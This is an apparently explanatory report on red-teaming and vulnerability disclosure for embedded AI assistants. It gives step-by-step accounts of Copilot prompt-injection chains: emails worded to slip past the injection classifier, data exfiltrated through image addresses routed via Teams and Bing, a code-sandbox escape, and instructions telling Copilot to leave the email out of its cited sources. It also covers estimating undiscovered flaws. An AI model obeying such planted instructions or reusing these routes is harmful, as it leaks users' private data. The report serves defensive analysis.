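The result depended heavily on which model was attacking. In the main comparison, weaker Gemini models failed to break Argon in any of the 100 scenarios within 150 tries. The 13 successes came when Argon itself was the attacker. A vendor that tested with one of the weaker models would have reported a perfect score, accurate only for that attacker. A test result should therefore include a date and a description of the attacker, because it loses value as better models become available to criminals.

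Attackers also did much better when they could learn from one scenario to the next. The older Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Argon in 34 scenarios when the attackers used a fixed set of strategies, but in only 5 when they started with none and added each new strategy that worked. An attacker could similarly practise against an embedded AI feature on their own account, then use what worked against many customers.

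The study tested models rather than finished products. The researchers switched off the separate filters that normally surround Gemini, and the actions were harmless, which gave the models less reason to refuse. In a smaller test with the filters on, a weaker attacker still succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that vendors should not rely only on training the model, which agrees with the older advice to limit what an assistant can do once an injection gets through.

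### What a vendor's red team can see and overlook

Besides the code and the system prompt, a vendor's own testers may be able to read a model's reasoning, the text it generates while working out an answer. Products often hide this text from users. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash successfully attacked Argon in 8 of 100 scenarios when it could see Argon's reasoning, and in none when it couldn't. An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can correct it, so a red team with this access should find more flaws than outsiders can with the same effort.

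Inside access doesn't help if the team looks in the wrong place. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that AI red teams concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it. They want red teams to start before anyone builds the product, by asking whether it needs AI at all and how people might misuse it, and to continue until the vendor retires it. The paper contains no measurements, but several flaws in embedded AI features support its argument. A red team that only sent malicious text to ServiceNow's model would not have found that every customer shared one credential. In SearchLeak, two of the three weaknesses were in the web page that displayed Copilot's answers.

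A red team also works within limits that its employer sets. If the team examines an assistant in March and another department connects it to staff mailboxes in June, the March results don't cover the mailboxes. A customer can ask which version the team tested, which tools and data sources were connected, and whether the team had permission to attack the older software as well as the AI.

### AI systems that review code

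AI has made some flaws much easier to find. In May 2026, Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* told customers to expect larger security updates for some time. Patch Tuesday is the day each month when Microsoft releases fixes for its installed software. The company had built a system that scans code with several AI models, and its staff had found a greater share of that month's flaws than in earlier months. Outside researchers using AI were finding similar problems.

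The number of flaws Microsoft fixed each month then rose quickly. Petri's *Microsoft May 2026 Patch Tuesday Updates* (2026) counted 138 in May, some of them in Copilot products. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review*, by the security vendor Qualys, counted 570 in July, 400 in August and 974 in September. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reported more than 1,400 in October, which exceeded the total for all of 2020, Microsoft's previous record year. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) put November's count at 1,093 and the year's total at over 5,100. A year earlier, Microsoft had averaged about 100 a month.

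Counts differ slightly depending on what each publication includes. The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026) gives more than 630 for July. It links the surge to powerful cybersecurity models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released earlier in the year. Microsoft also credits language models for the volume. If that explanation is right, the surge reflects better searching rather than more careless programming, and most of these flaws had presumably been in the code for some time.

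Microsoft said most of its AI-assisted findings belonged to "well-understood vulnerability categories". Ordinary code suits this kind of search. If a programmer forgot to check whether a user may open a record, an AI reviewer can read the relevant function, notice the missing check and write a test that tries to open a record without permission. If the record opens, the flaw is real. After the programmer adds the check, the same attempt should fail every time.

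A flaw in a model's behaviour is much harder to find by reading code than an ordinary software flaw, because no single line makes an assistant follow instructions in a stranger's email. Testers have to send messages and see what happens, and an attack that fails after a repair may still succeed on a later try.

Embedded AI features contain flaws in both ordinary code and model behaviour, often in the same attack chain. In CoSnitch, ordinary code ran a question automatically when a link contained the right setting, which a reviewer with access to the code could have found. Copilot also followed instructions hidden in a web page, which was a flaw in the model's behaviour. Fixing the code can break the chain even if the model's behaviour stays the same. In SearchLeak, the chain would have broken if the page had waited for the safety filter before displaying an image.

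A vendor's report of thousands of AI-assisted fixes provides good evidence about its search for coding errors but very little about prompt injection. The monthly totals are also a poor guide to hosted features because they mainly cover software that customers install.

### Accidents and real attacks

People find some flaws when something odd happens during ordinary work, as when one user found that entries were missing from Copilot's audit log. This depends on the person noticing the problem and knowing enough to recognise it as a security matter. Failures that happen often and leave something visible are more likely to be found this way.

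Real attacks also reveal flaws, though only a small fraction of the known ones. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Chris Goettl of the software firm Ivanti told Krebs on Security that by November 2026, vendors and researchers had registered about 95,000 CVEs that year and CISA had added 217 entries to its catalogue. As of October, 26 of the year's additions were Microsoft flaws.

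Those figures are useful for deciding which installed software to patch first, but they are less reassuring about AI features. The catalogue identifies flaws by CVE, so it can't list a flaw in a hosted service that never received a CVE. Someone also has to notice an attack before the flaw can be listed, and successful attacks in the Gray Swan competition generally left no sign in the AI's answer.

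Varonis reports no evidence that anyone used CoSnitch against real victims. It also reports that the attack on Copilot's memory created no file, network connection or log entry that security software would flag. The only record was in Copilot's memory settings, which few people check. If an attack leaves so few traces, the absence of known victims is weak evidence that there were none.

### What reporting rules encourage people to find

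Researchers have limited time, so many will look for flaws that a vendor will accept and perhaps pay for. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. These belonged to AI developers (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), public databases, and organisations that coordinate security reports. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

A study of flaw reporting for 12 AI systems found that researchers often didn't know where to report a flaw or whether a particular programme would accept it. OpenAI had more than one form that could cover the same problem. Google's reward programme for AI flaws divided prompt attacks into four categories and accepted three of them, sending reports about harmful content to other channels. Only 3 of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, while 9 allowed public disclosure. The forms had between 7 and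 53 fields.

Embedded AI features make the choice harder because they usually involve more than one company. If a researcher gets a help-desk assistant to obey an instruction in a ticket, the fault might lie in the model, in the software vendor's system prompt or in a tool with too much access. The researcher may not even know which company supplied the model. None of the 12 systems belonged to a specialist vendor of help-desk or customer-record software, so the survey shows little about how such companies handle reports.

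Reporting a flaw to only one company may also leave others exposed. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and ran them against the other models in their competition. The attacks worked between 44% and 81% of the time, so the developers of those models would have benefited from a report about Opus. The organisers passed results to the developers concerned and to government institutes. Outside such arrangements, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors.

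One practical reason for vendors to keep a bounty programme narrow is that a genuine attack may fail when they try to repeat it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many no longer worked. Staff therefore have to try a reported attack repeatedly, and they need details that many report forms don't request. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and whether the reporter used a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

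Another reason is duplication. Participants in LLMail-Inject produced about 29,000 distinct prompts that triggered the assistant's email tool. A vendor that paid a bounty for every working prompt could spend its budget on rewordings of the same idea. It may also be hard for a vendor to judge whether a rude or misleading answer is a security flaw, while a missing permission check is easy to classify.

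Careful rules are a better response to these problems than excluding prompt injection altogether. The second phase of LLMail-Inject automatically blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks, and a bounty could similarly pay only for new methods. A vendor can accept reports that don't qualify for money, and it can reward evidence that data crossed a boundary without asking the researcher to explain the model's behaviour.

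A narrow scope can discourage researchers from reporting modest weaknesses, which serious attacks often combine. AppOmni judged ServiceNow's shared credential fairly minor until it found an AI agent that an impostor could reach. If a programme pays only for a complete theft of data, a researcher who finds just one of the weaknesses needed has little reason to report it. The vendor, who can see the rest of the product, might have recognised how that weakness could be combined with others.

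Longpre and colleagues built their own reporting system, also called FLARE-AI, which accepts every kind of AI flaw and sorts reports afterwards. Reporters first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence. Their answers determine which questions appear next. Only six fields are required, and reporters can send the finished report to several companies and coordinators at once.

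Security researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI on real flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes in the form. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system produces more reports or faster repairs. They acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so by default FLARE-AI generates the report for the researcher without storing a copy.

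Some competitions have begun to test products more like those customers use. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated its prompt-injection competition several times since late 2025. It has also organised a three-week public bounty, which AI developers are jointly funding, for attacks on production agents (models together with the software that runs them in real use). This format can reveal flaws in the surrounding software that a test of the model alone would miss, but it may miss flaws that depend on the permissions and connections of a particular company's help-desk assistant.

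### Legal protection for researchers

A researcher who attacks a live service without permission may break its terms of use or a law against unauthorised access to computers. A vendor can reduce that risk by offering a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. It may also protect their accounts from suspension.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and specialists in security, machine learning, law and policy, argued that AI developers should offer such legal protection and accept a broad range of reports. It also called for standard report forms and a shared way to notify every company a flaw might affect. FLARE-AI supplies a form and a way to distribute it, but only vendors and lawmakers can provide the legal protection.

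A vendor's promise to a researcher covers only that vendor. Because Rovo connects to other companies' platforms, a test of it may send requests to companies that have promised the researcher nothing. The rules may also forbid the test that would show a customer whether an attacker could get from one customer's data to another's. Vendors reasonably prohibit researchers from opening other customers' data. Researchers can comply by using invented records in a single test account, but that doesn't test the separation between customers. A vendor could allow that test safely by giving researchers two separate test organisations and permission to try to cross between them.

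## What remains after a disclosed flaw is fixed: the Copilot record, 2025–2026

Between June 2025 and December 2026, security firms published five named attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistants: EchoLeak, Reprompt, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak. Microsoft had fixed the flaws behind each attack by the time the details came out. These attacks are unusually well documented, so they are a good test of how much an outsider can learn from a fix.

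Two products share the Copilot name. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is for organisations and searches their email, chats and files. Reprompt and CoSnitch affected consumer Copilot, also called Copilot Personal, which is for individuals and can connect to their own accounts, such as Gmail. The two products have different web addresses and safeguards, so a fix to one may not protect the other.

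### EchoLeak, step by step

EchoLeak was a zero-click attack, which means it required nothing from the victim beyond ordinary use of the product. The attacker sent an employee an email, and the theft happened when the employee later asked Copilot a routine question. The fullest account is Ravia's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025). Ravia led the research team at Aim Security, a security vendor that Cato Networks later bought.

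Copilot first had to retrieve the email. The researchers assumed that its search looked for passages close in meaning to the question, and that a short email would therefore match only a few questions. So they wrote a long one that the search would probably split into pieces. Each piece had a heading on a different office subject, such as onboarding or leave, followed by the same instructions. An employee's question about any of those subjects would probably cause Copilot to retrieve the email.

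The email then had to get past Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections. The researchers got it through by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the recipient and never mentioning Copilot or AI.

The attack next had to get past the filter on Copilot's answers. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for links, headings and images, and ordinary code removed links to outside sites before the employee saw them. The code recognised links written the usual way, with the address straight after the link's text, but missed those with the address on a separate line. It also missed images written that way, and a browser loads images without a click. So the email told Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information available and put it into the address of an image.

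The browser would load images only from a list of approved sites, and the attacker's site wasn't on it. The researchers searched the list for a site that would forward a request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Then they found a Microsoft Teams address that would fetch any outside page named in the request. The browser contacted Teams, which the list allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

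The email also included a request that its reader not refer to it, "for compliance reasons", so Copilot left the email out of its cited sources. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) confirms. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, some repairs were in place by April and a full server-side fix came in May. The advisory and Aim's account were published on June 11.

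The public record contains far more about the attack than about the repair. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the official entry, describes the flaw in one sentence, which doesn't mention email, links, images or Teams. Reddy and Gujral, working only from public information, report that Microsoft began removing embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside email. They add that its patches reportedly introduced options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. They did not test any of these changes.

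### Three attacks that began with a link

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on consumer Copilot that took one click. A link to Copilot could carry a prompt, which Copilot ran as soon as the page opened. A safeguard removed private data from a web address before Copilot fetched it, but it checked only the first request. The researchers therefore told Copilot to do everything twice. In one test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the address on the first try and sent it on the second.

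The attacker's server could then reply with more instructions, such as requests for the user's location and then a summary of their last conversation. Nobody could tell from the original link what data would be taken, and the attack continued after the victim closed the tab.

BeyondMachines dates Varonis' report of Reprompt to August 31, 2025, and the fix to January 13, 2026. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) appeared the next day. Windows Central (2026) told readers that the exploit no longer posed any risk to them. As far as anyone knows, that was true of Reprompt. But Varonis had already told Microsoft in December 2025 about CoSnitch, another attack on consumer Copilot that began with a link, and Microsoft shipped no fix for it until August 18, 2026.

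CoSnitch, which the researchers found partly by questioning Copilot about itself, had the same kind of entry and exit as Reprompt. But the ordinary link, which had run the question at once in Reprompt, now only filled in the chat box, and the researchers needed the undocumented setting to run it. Microsoft may have changed how ordinary links worked between the two reports and left the old setting in place, but Varonis does not explain the difference.

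When Varonis published Reprompt in January, it said that Microsoft 365 Copilot customers were not affected. Five months later it published SearchLeak, in which Reprompt's first step, a link carrying a question, worked on the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis says it was surprised, because the business product was supposed to have extra safeguards. The January statement wasn't necessarily wrong, since the complete Reprompt attack may have failed against the business product even though its first step worked on one page. But a customer who read "not affected" could easily have concluded that somebody had checked every page.

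The SearchLeak link pointed to Microsoft's own site, so a filter that blocks suspicious domains would not have stopped it. Copilot put the data into an image address. As a safeguard, Microsoft's page added a marker that makes a browser show code as plain text, but only once the answer was finished, and by then the browser had already requested the image. Bing's search-by-image service, which fetches pictures to analyse them, then passed the data on.

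The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that the most urgent targets were login codes and password-reset links, which often stay valid for several minutes. Microsoft's June 4, 2026 advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, describes the flaw in one sentence and classifies it as command injection.

### ReLeak

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot on December 3, 2026. Cato AI Labs, the former Aim team that had found EchoLeak, found these too. Like EchoLeak, each began with an email that the victim didn't need to open. Copilot retrieved the email while answering an ordinary question and followed the instructions inside. Microsoft's injection defences stopped none of the three chains, which differed in how they got the data out.

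One route for getting data out used an image address and Bing. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, says this route resembles SearchLeak's, except that SearchLeak needed a click.

Another attack used Copilot's ability to create files. Instructions in the email made Copilot save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with confidential data in its address. Microsoft's servers then opened the link while processing the new file in the background. In Cato's tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if the employee never opened the document, so an employee could not have noticed the leak by watching Copilot's answer.

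The remaining chain used the code interpreter, a tool that lets Copilot write and run short programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what they can reach. Antipov reports that Microsoft's documentation guaranteed no network traffic in or out. Cato's researchers still got a program to send data directly to an outside server. Microsoft first rated this flaw 7.4 out of 10, then raised the rating to 8.6.

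An assessor using the inventory described earlier would probably have marked the sandbox as closed, because the vendor's documentation said that ordinary code blocked it. The entry would have been reasonable but wrong. Documentation is evidence of what the vendor intended to build, so a guarantee of this kind still needs a test where the customer can run one.

### Dates and elapsed times

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) dates each ReLeak fix, and *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) gives the same three dates. Faisal says the flaws were reported between July 29 and August 20 but doesn't give a separate report date for each. The last column therefore shows a range wherever the public accounts give only a month or a period.

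| Attack | Entry | Exit | Reported | Fixed | Published | Days from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft 365 Copilot** | | | | | | |
| EchoLeak | Email | Image, through Teams | January 2025 | May 2025 | June 11, 2025 | 90–150 |
| SearchLeak | Link | Image, through Bing | Unknown | Unknown (advisory June 4, 2026) | June 15, 2026 | Unknown |
| ReLeak: code | Email | Program in the sandbox | July 29–August 20, 2026 | September 17, 2026 | December 3, 2026 | 28–50 |
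| ReLeak: files | Email | Link in a saved file | July 29–August 20, 2026 | November 11, 2026 | December 3, 2026 | 83–105 |
| ReLeak: images | Email | Image, through Bing | July 29–August 20, 2026 | November 15, 2026 | December 3, 2026 | 87–109 |
| **Consumer Copilot** | | | | | | |
| Reprompt | Link | Web address that Copilot fetched | August 31, 2025 | January 13, 2026 | By January 14, 2026 | 135 |
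| CoSnitch | Link | Web address that Copilot fetched | December 2025 | August 18, 2026 | August 18, 2026 | 230–260 |

Customers remained exposed between report and fix, and they could not have known it. The time Microsoft took to fix flaws shows no steady trend. It fixed the ReLeak flaws faster than CoSnitch, and it fixed the sandbox flaw, the one it rated critical, first. But closing a hole in a sandbox is a different job from changing how a chat page handles links, and seven cases across two products are too few to show that Microsoft has become quicker.

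### How deep each fix went

A flaw can be fixed at three levels. The shallowest fix blocks one route, for example by stopping the Teams address from fetching outside pages. This stops the reported attack, but an attacker may be able to use another approved site in the same way.

A deeper repair closes a whole class of routes. For images, Reddy and Gujral suggest a proxy that handles every image and fetches only addresses with a valid signature. If only Microsoft's own code could create the signature, the proxy would reject any address the model had assembled, whichever site it named. This would have blocked the image routes in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak chains, but not the routes through saved files or the sandbox.

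The most thorough fix is to change the design so that a stranger's text can't determine what happens to private data. One way to do this is information-flow control, in which ordinary code labels each piece of data by its source and how secret it is, and anything made from that data carries the same labels. If Copilot used both a stranger's email and an internal document to write an answer or a file, the result would carry both labels, and the code would block any part of it from triggering an outside request. This doesn't depend on recognising the attack, and it also covers new ways for data to leave that the vendor adds later, provided each one checks the labels. But many useful answers mix outside and internal material, so a strict version would block a lot of legitimate work.

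In July 2025, a month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft described FIDES, its own information-flow control system, as research towards its next generation of defences. Its guidance for developers now recommends information-flow control as one of several layers of defence. None of the published accounts of the five attacks describes a fix that uses it.

The next table gives the depth that the public evidence supports for each fix.

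| Fix | What the evidence supports | Reason for doubting a deeper repair |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | One route blocked, with some filtering of outside email | Bing, another approved site, still forwarded data in 2026 |
| Reprompt | One route blocked | CoSnitch had a similar entry and exit and needed its own fix seven months later |
| SearchLeak | One route blocked | Cato reported a similar Bing exit 55 to 77 days after the advisory |
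| CoSnitch | The reported attack blocked | No public description of the repair |
| ReLeak | Three routes blocked | No public description of the repairs, and little time for anyone to test them |

Microsoft may have done more in private than the table shows, particularly for CoSnitch and ReLeak, about which little information is available. TechRadar could report only that Microsoft had patched CoSnitch on its servers.

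The evidence on SearchLeak is stronger because a similar exit worked so soon afterwards, which means the June repair had left the class open. Cato either used the same Bing service as Varonis, which the repair had not closed, or found a different one that Microsoft had missed when it closed the first.

Most of the Copilot attacks are not known to have defeated an earlier fix, though some press accounts suggest otherwise. The Next Web, for example, wrote that EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak each bypassed protections that the previous fix was supposed to establish. But Reprompt affected a different product from EchoLeak, and Varonis hasn't said when it found SearchLeak. Varonis reported CoSnitch before Reprompt, so CoSnitch can't have begun as a way around the Reprompt fix. The attacks do share causes, which is a reason to doubt that the fixes addressed those causes.

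### Has Copilot become safer?

According to Faisal, Cato thinks that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells products that protect AI assistants, so its business benefits from this judgement. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that in the summer of 2026 a stranger's email could still get past Microsoft's injection defences and direct Copilot, as one could in January 2025. By then Copilot could also do more, and two of the new attacks depended on saving files and running code. Zenity Labs, part of another security vendor, made a similar complaint about EchoLeak itself, whose techniques researchers had known for one to two years.

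Three successful chains don't show how often such attacks work, or how much effort they now take. Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. They may have needed the help because Copilot had become harder to attack, or the agents may just have reduced the work of searching. A count of attempts and failures would help to show which, but the published reports don't include one.

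Microsoft tries to prevent and detect prompt injections but does not rely on stopping them all. It says it designs its products so that an injection that gets through does no harm. To do this, it limits what Copilot can read, blocks known ways of sending data out and requires the user's approval for some actions. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Microsoft also mentions its own red-team exercises and reports that several earlier attacks on Copilot could no longer be reproduced.

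This strategy is reasonable and agrees with most independent advice about prompt injection. But it depends on the exits being closed whenever an injection gets through, so ReLeak is a more serious failure than the missed emails alone would be. Three exits were open at the same time, including one that Microsoft's documentation had ruled out.

The number of attacks is a poor measure of Copilot's security, because more searching can produce more findings even while a product improves. Two research teams, both at firms that sell security for AI, found all five. If they had spent those 18 months on another vendor's assistant, Copilot's public record would look much cleaner without the product being any safer.

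The record includes more than the five named attacks. MITRE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records another flaw in the same product in March 2026, and GCVE's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) records one more in May. The May entry has the same title, type and one-sentence description as SearchLeak's, but an outsider can't tell whether the two flaws are closely related or unrelated. Counting such entries therefore reveals little about how many flaws remain, and estimating that number requires a different method.

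### Looking for variants

A variant is a new flaw with the same underlying cause as one already fixed. In variant analysis, a vendor finds the cause of a reported flaw and searches for other places where the same cause could do harm. Microsoft says it normally does this and protects against the general class of a reported issue, "including variants". Its example is a report by the researcher Johann Rehberger, who had extracted data through an image address. Microsoft blocked that method with ordinary code and then took similar steps against certain untrusted links.

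What the search finds depends on how broadly the vendor states the cause. EchoLeak's last step could have at least four descriptions:

- A particular Teams address fetches outside pages.
- Some approved image sites fetch outside pages.
- Some Microsoft services will contact an address that the model has written.
- The model follows instructions in a stranger's email.

Under the narrowest description of the flaw, there is nothing more to look for once Teams is fixed. A slightly broader description suggests checking the other approved sites, which Ravia published in full. The list had 29 different entries, two of them for Bing, so someone could have tested them all for this behaviour fairly quickly. That might have exposed the way out through Bing a year before SearchLeak. Microsoft may have run such a test and missed the problem, or the Bing service may have behaved differently in 2025.

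The third description would also cover the background processing of saved files, which involves no browser or image. The broadest description is true, but it applies to everything Copilot reads, so it doesn't give engineers a list to work through. A vendor would do best to start from the broadest description that still leads to a list, and to search again whenever the product gains an ability. For instance, when Copilot began to save files, someone needed to ask which programs would open them.

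Outsiders, including criminals, can do variant analysis too. Anyone who read Aim's account in June 2025 had the list of approved sites and a clear explanation of what to look for. After SearchLeak, Varonis explicitly advised reviewing any approved domain that fetches addresses supplied by users. A vendor therefore has good reason to finish its own search before the details become public. Microsoft had a few weeks between the last fix and publication with EchoLeak and ReLeak, but with CoSnitch both came on the same day.

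### Questions for the vendor after a fix

A customer can start by asking what the root cause was and which weaknesses in the chain the vendor repaired. SearchLeak needed three weaknesses, so repairing any one of them would have stopped it, and the advisory would have looked the same whether Microsoft repaired one or all three. An attacker could reuse any weakness that remained. The vendor can give a useful answer without publishing its source code by explaining what changed at each step, and whether ordinary code now blocks the step or a filter only makes it less likely to work.

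The customer should then ask which related features the vendor checked. A statement that "other products are not affected" could mean that someone tested each step of the attack in every product, or only that the complete attack failed. According to Antipov, agents that customers build with two other Microsoft tools, Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, can also use the code interpreter. Nobody has publicly confirmed whether the sandbox flaw affected them. A company that uses those tools has to ask directly, because the ReLeak fix dates apply only to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

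A fixed flaw can come back. Reddy and Gujral recommend turning each discovered failure into a regression test, an automatic check that the vendor repeats after later changes. This is simple for ordinary code. The vendor can send the Teams service a request to fetch an outside address and confirm that the service refuses, and the result should be the same every time. A test of the model has to run many times because the result can vary. If an injection still works one time in twenty, all 20 attempts in a batch will fail about 36% of the time, and the flaw will look fixed. The customer can ask how many attempts the vendor makes, whether it varies the wording, and whether it repeats the test when it changes the model.

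Whether anyone used a flaw before it was fixed is the hardest thing to establish. No public account of the five attacks reports a real victim. For EchoLeak, Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, but doesn't say how Microsoft checked. The official record lists exploitation as "none", an assessment that the US agency CISA entered on June 14, 2025, three days after publication. For ReLeak, the introduction to Faisal's article says the statement that no customers were affected came from Microsoft, but the article's body and AIAIAI.FYI both attribute it to Cato. The difference matters because Cato can't search Microsoft's logs.

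Microsoft is much better placed to look for past thefts. In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and two of the three ReLeak chains, its own servers sent the final request to the attacker. If it kept records of those requests, it could search them for unfamiliar addresses containing long strings of encoded text. A customer should ask whether the vendor ran this search, how far back its records went and what kind of theft it would have missed. EchoLeak worked for at least three months after Aim reported it, so a vendor that kept such records for only 30 days could not have ruled out an earlier theft.

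## Estimating how many flaws are still undiscovered

Residual flaws are those that remain undiscovered after a given amount of testing and fixing. Nobody can count them directly, but researchers can estimate their number from how often separate searches find the same flaw. When two capable teams find mostly the same flaws, there are probably few others that they could find, whereas little overlap suggests there are many.

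### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate how many frogs live in a pond by catching some, marking them and letting them go. Later they catch more and check what share are marked. The same reasoning works for flaws if two teams search a product separately.

Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in an AI feature, another team finds 10, and 4 flaws are on both lists. The team with 10 findings found 4 of the other team's 12, or one in three. If it finds one in three of all flaws, its 10 findings point to a total of about 30. With *n₁* and *n₂* for the teams' findings and *m* for the shared ones, the formula is

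*N* ≈ *n₁* × *n₂* / *m* = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Between them the teams found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, so about 12 remain.

This formula tends to give too high an answer when the teams share few flaws, and it gives no answer when they share none. Chapman's correction reduces the problem:

*N* ≈ (*n₁* + 1)(*n₂* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = 13 × 11 / 5 − 1 = 27.6

That leaves about 10 flaws. Both estimates are rough because they depend heavily on the four shared findings. The usual 95% interval around Chapman's estimate runs from about 14 to 41. The teams have already found 18, so anywhere from 0 to 23 flaws could remain.

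Software engineers began using the method in the early 1990s for inspections, in which several people read a design document and list its defects. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, traces this use to Eick and colleagues in 1992. They applied it to 13 review sessions but did not know the true number of defects. Briand and colleagues later used documents containing 15 to 29 known defects, so they could check the estimates. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for usable results, which is another reason to treat an estimate from two teams as a rough guide.

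In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) suggested extending the method to security by hiring three or more independent teams to attack the same target. He knew of nobody who had yet used it to estimate undiscovered security flaws.

### When the estimate is too low or too high

Capture-recapture assumes that the product stays the same between searches, that the teams work independently, and that someone can tell when both have found the same flaw. One team can be better than the other without biasing the result, but each team should be about as likely to find one flaw as any other, which is rarely true in practice.

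Two hypothetical products each have 40 flaws. In the first, 10 flaws are easy to find and 30 are hard, and each team finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. In the second, 20 flaws are in the web code and 20 are in how the AI handles outside text. One team finds 50% of the web flaws and 10% of the AI flaws, and the other finds 10% of the web flaws and 50% of the AI flaws. The table shows the average results.

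| | True total | Each team finds | Shared | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some flaws are much easier | 40 | 11 | 6.7 | 18 |
| The teams specialise | 40 | 12 | 2 | 72 |

When some flaws are easy to find, both teams find them, and the large overlap makes the search look nearly complete. The estimate is then about 3 remaining flaws, when the true number is about 25. Teams with different specialties find too few of the same flaws, which makes the product look worse than it is.

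Geer describes a remedy that Vander Wiel and Votta proposed in 1993, grouping flaws of similar difficulty and estimating each group separately. This works well for the specialist teams, where each kind of flaw gives 10 × 2 / 1 = 20, for a total of 40. It works badly for the hard flaws in the other product, because each team finds about 3 of the 30 and most pairs of teams would have none in common.

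Real flaws differ greatly in how hard they are to find. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive AI models on 95 flaws in open-source software. The researchers work for AISLE, a security vendor whose own AI had found all 95. In one version of the test, each model searched four times, and 21 flaws were found by every model and 11 by none. If the flaws had been equally hard to find and the models' searches independent, each group would on average have contained less than one flaw. Most of the flaws that every model found were in JavaScript or PHP, and most of those that every model missed were in C. The researchers also helped the models by telling them which files to examine.

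A bad estimate can look as precise as a good one. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from all of several incomplete logs. Theodoro, who works on a commercial AI gateway, checked the estimates against known true counts. In one simulated environment, the 95% intervals contained the true count about 95% of the time when an exact identifier linked the records, but 40% of the time when Theodoro matched records by what the action did. Nothing in the output revealed the problem. Estimates of undiscovered flaws carry the same risk if reports are matched because they describe similar attacks.

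### The chance that the next report is new

A vendor with a bug bounty has a stream of reports instead of two teams' lists. It can use Good–Turing estimation to estimate the chance that the next report concerns a new flaw. That chance is about *f₁*/*n*, where *f₁* is the number of flaws reported exactly once and *n* is the total number of reports. If 10 of 40 reports concern flaws that nobody else reported, the chance is about 10/40, or 25%.

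This is because a report picked at random from the 40 would have been new to someone who had read the other 39 only if none of them covered the same flaw. Ten of the 40 reports meet that condition.

The 25% doesn't reveal how many flaws remain, since there could be a few that are fairly easy to find or hundreds that are each very hard. A formula by Anne Chao gives a rough minimum by also using *f₂*, the number of flaws with exactly two reports. If there are five of those, the number undiscovered is at least about

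(*n* − 1)/*n* × *f₁*²/(2*f₂*) = 39/40 × 100/10 ≈ 10

Good–Turing assumes that future reports will arise in the same way as past ones, but bug bounties disturb this pattern. People stop reporting a flaw once the vendor has fixed it, and a programme that pays only the first finder gives others little reason to report one they know someone else has found. As a result, more flaws are reported only once, however thoroughly people have searched. Publicity can have the opposite effect if many people copy one attack and report it.

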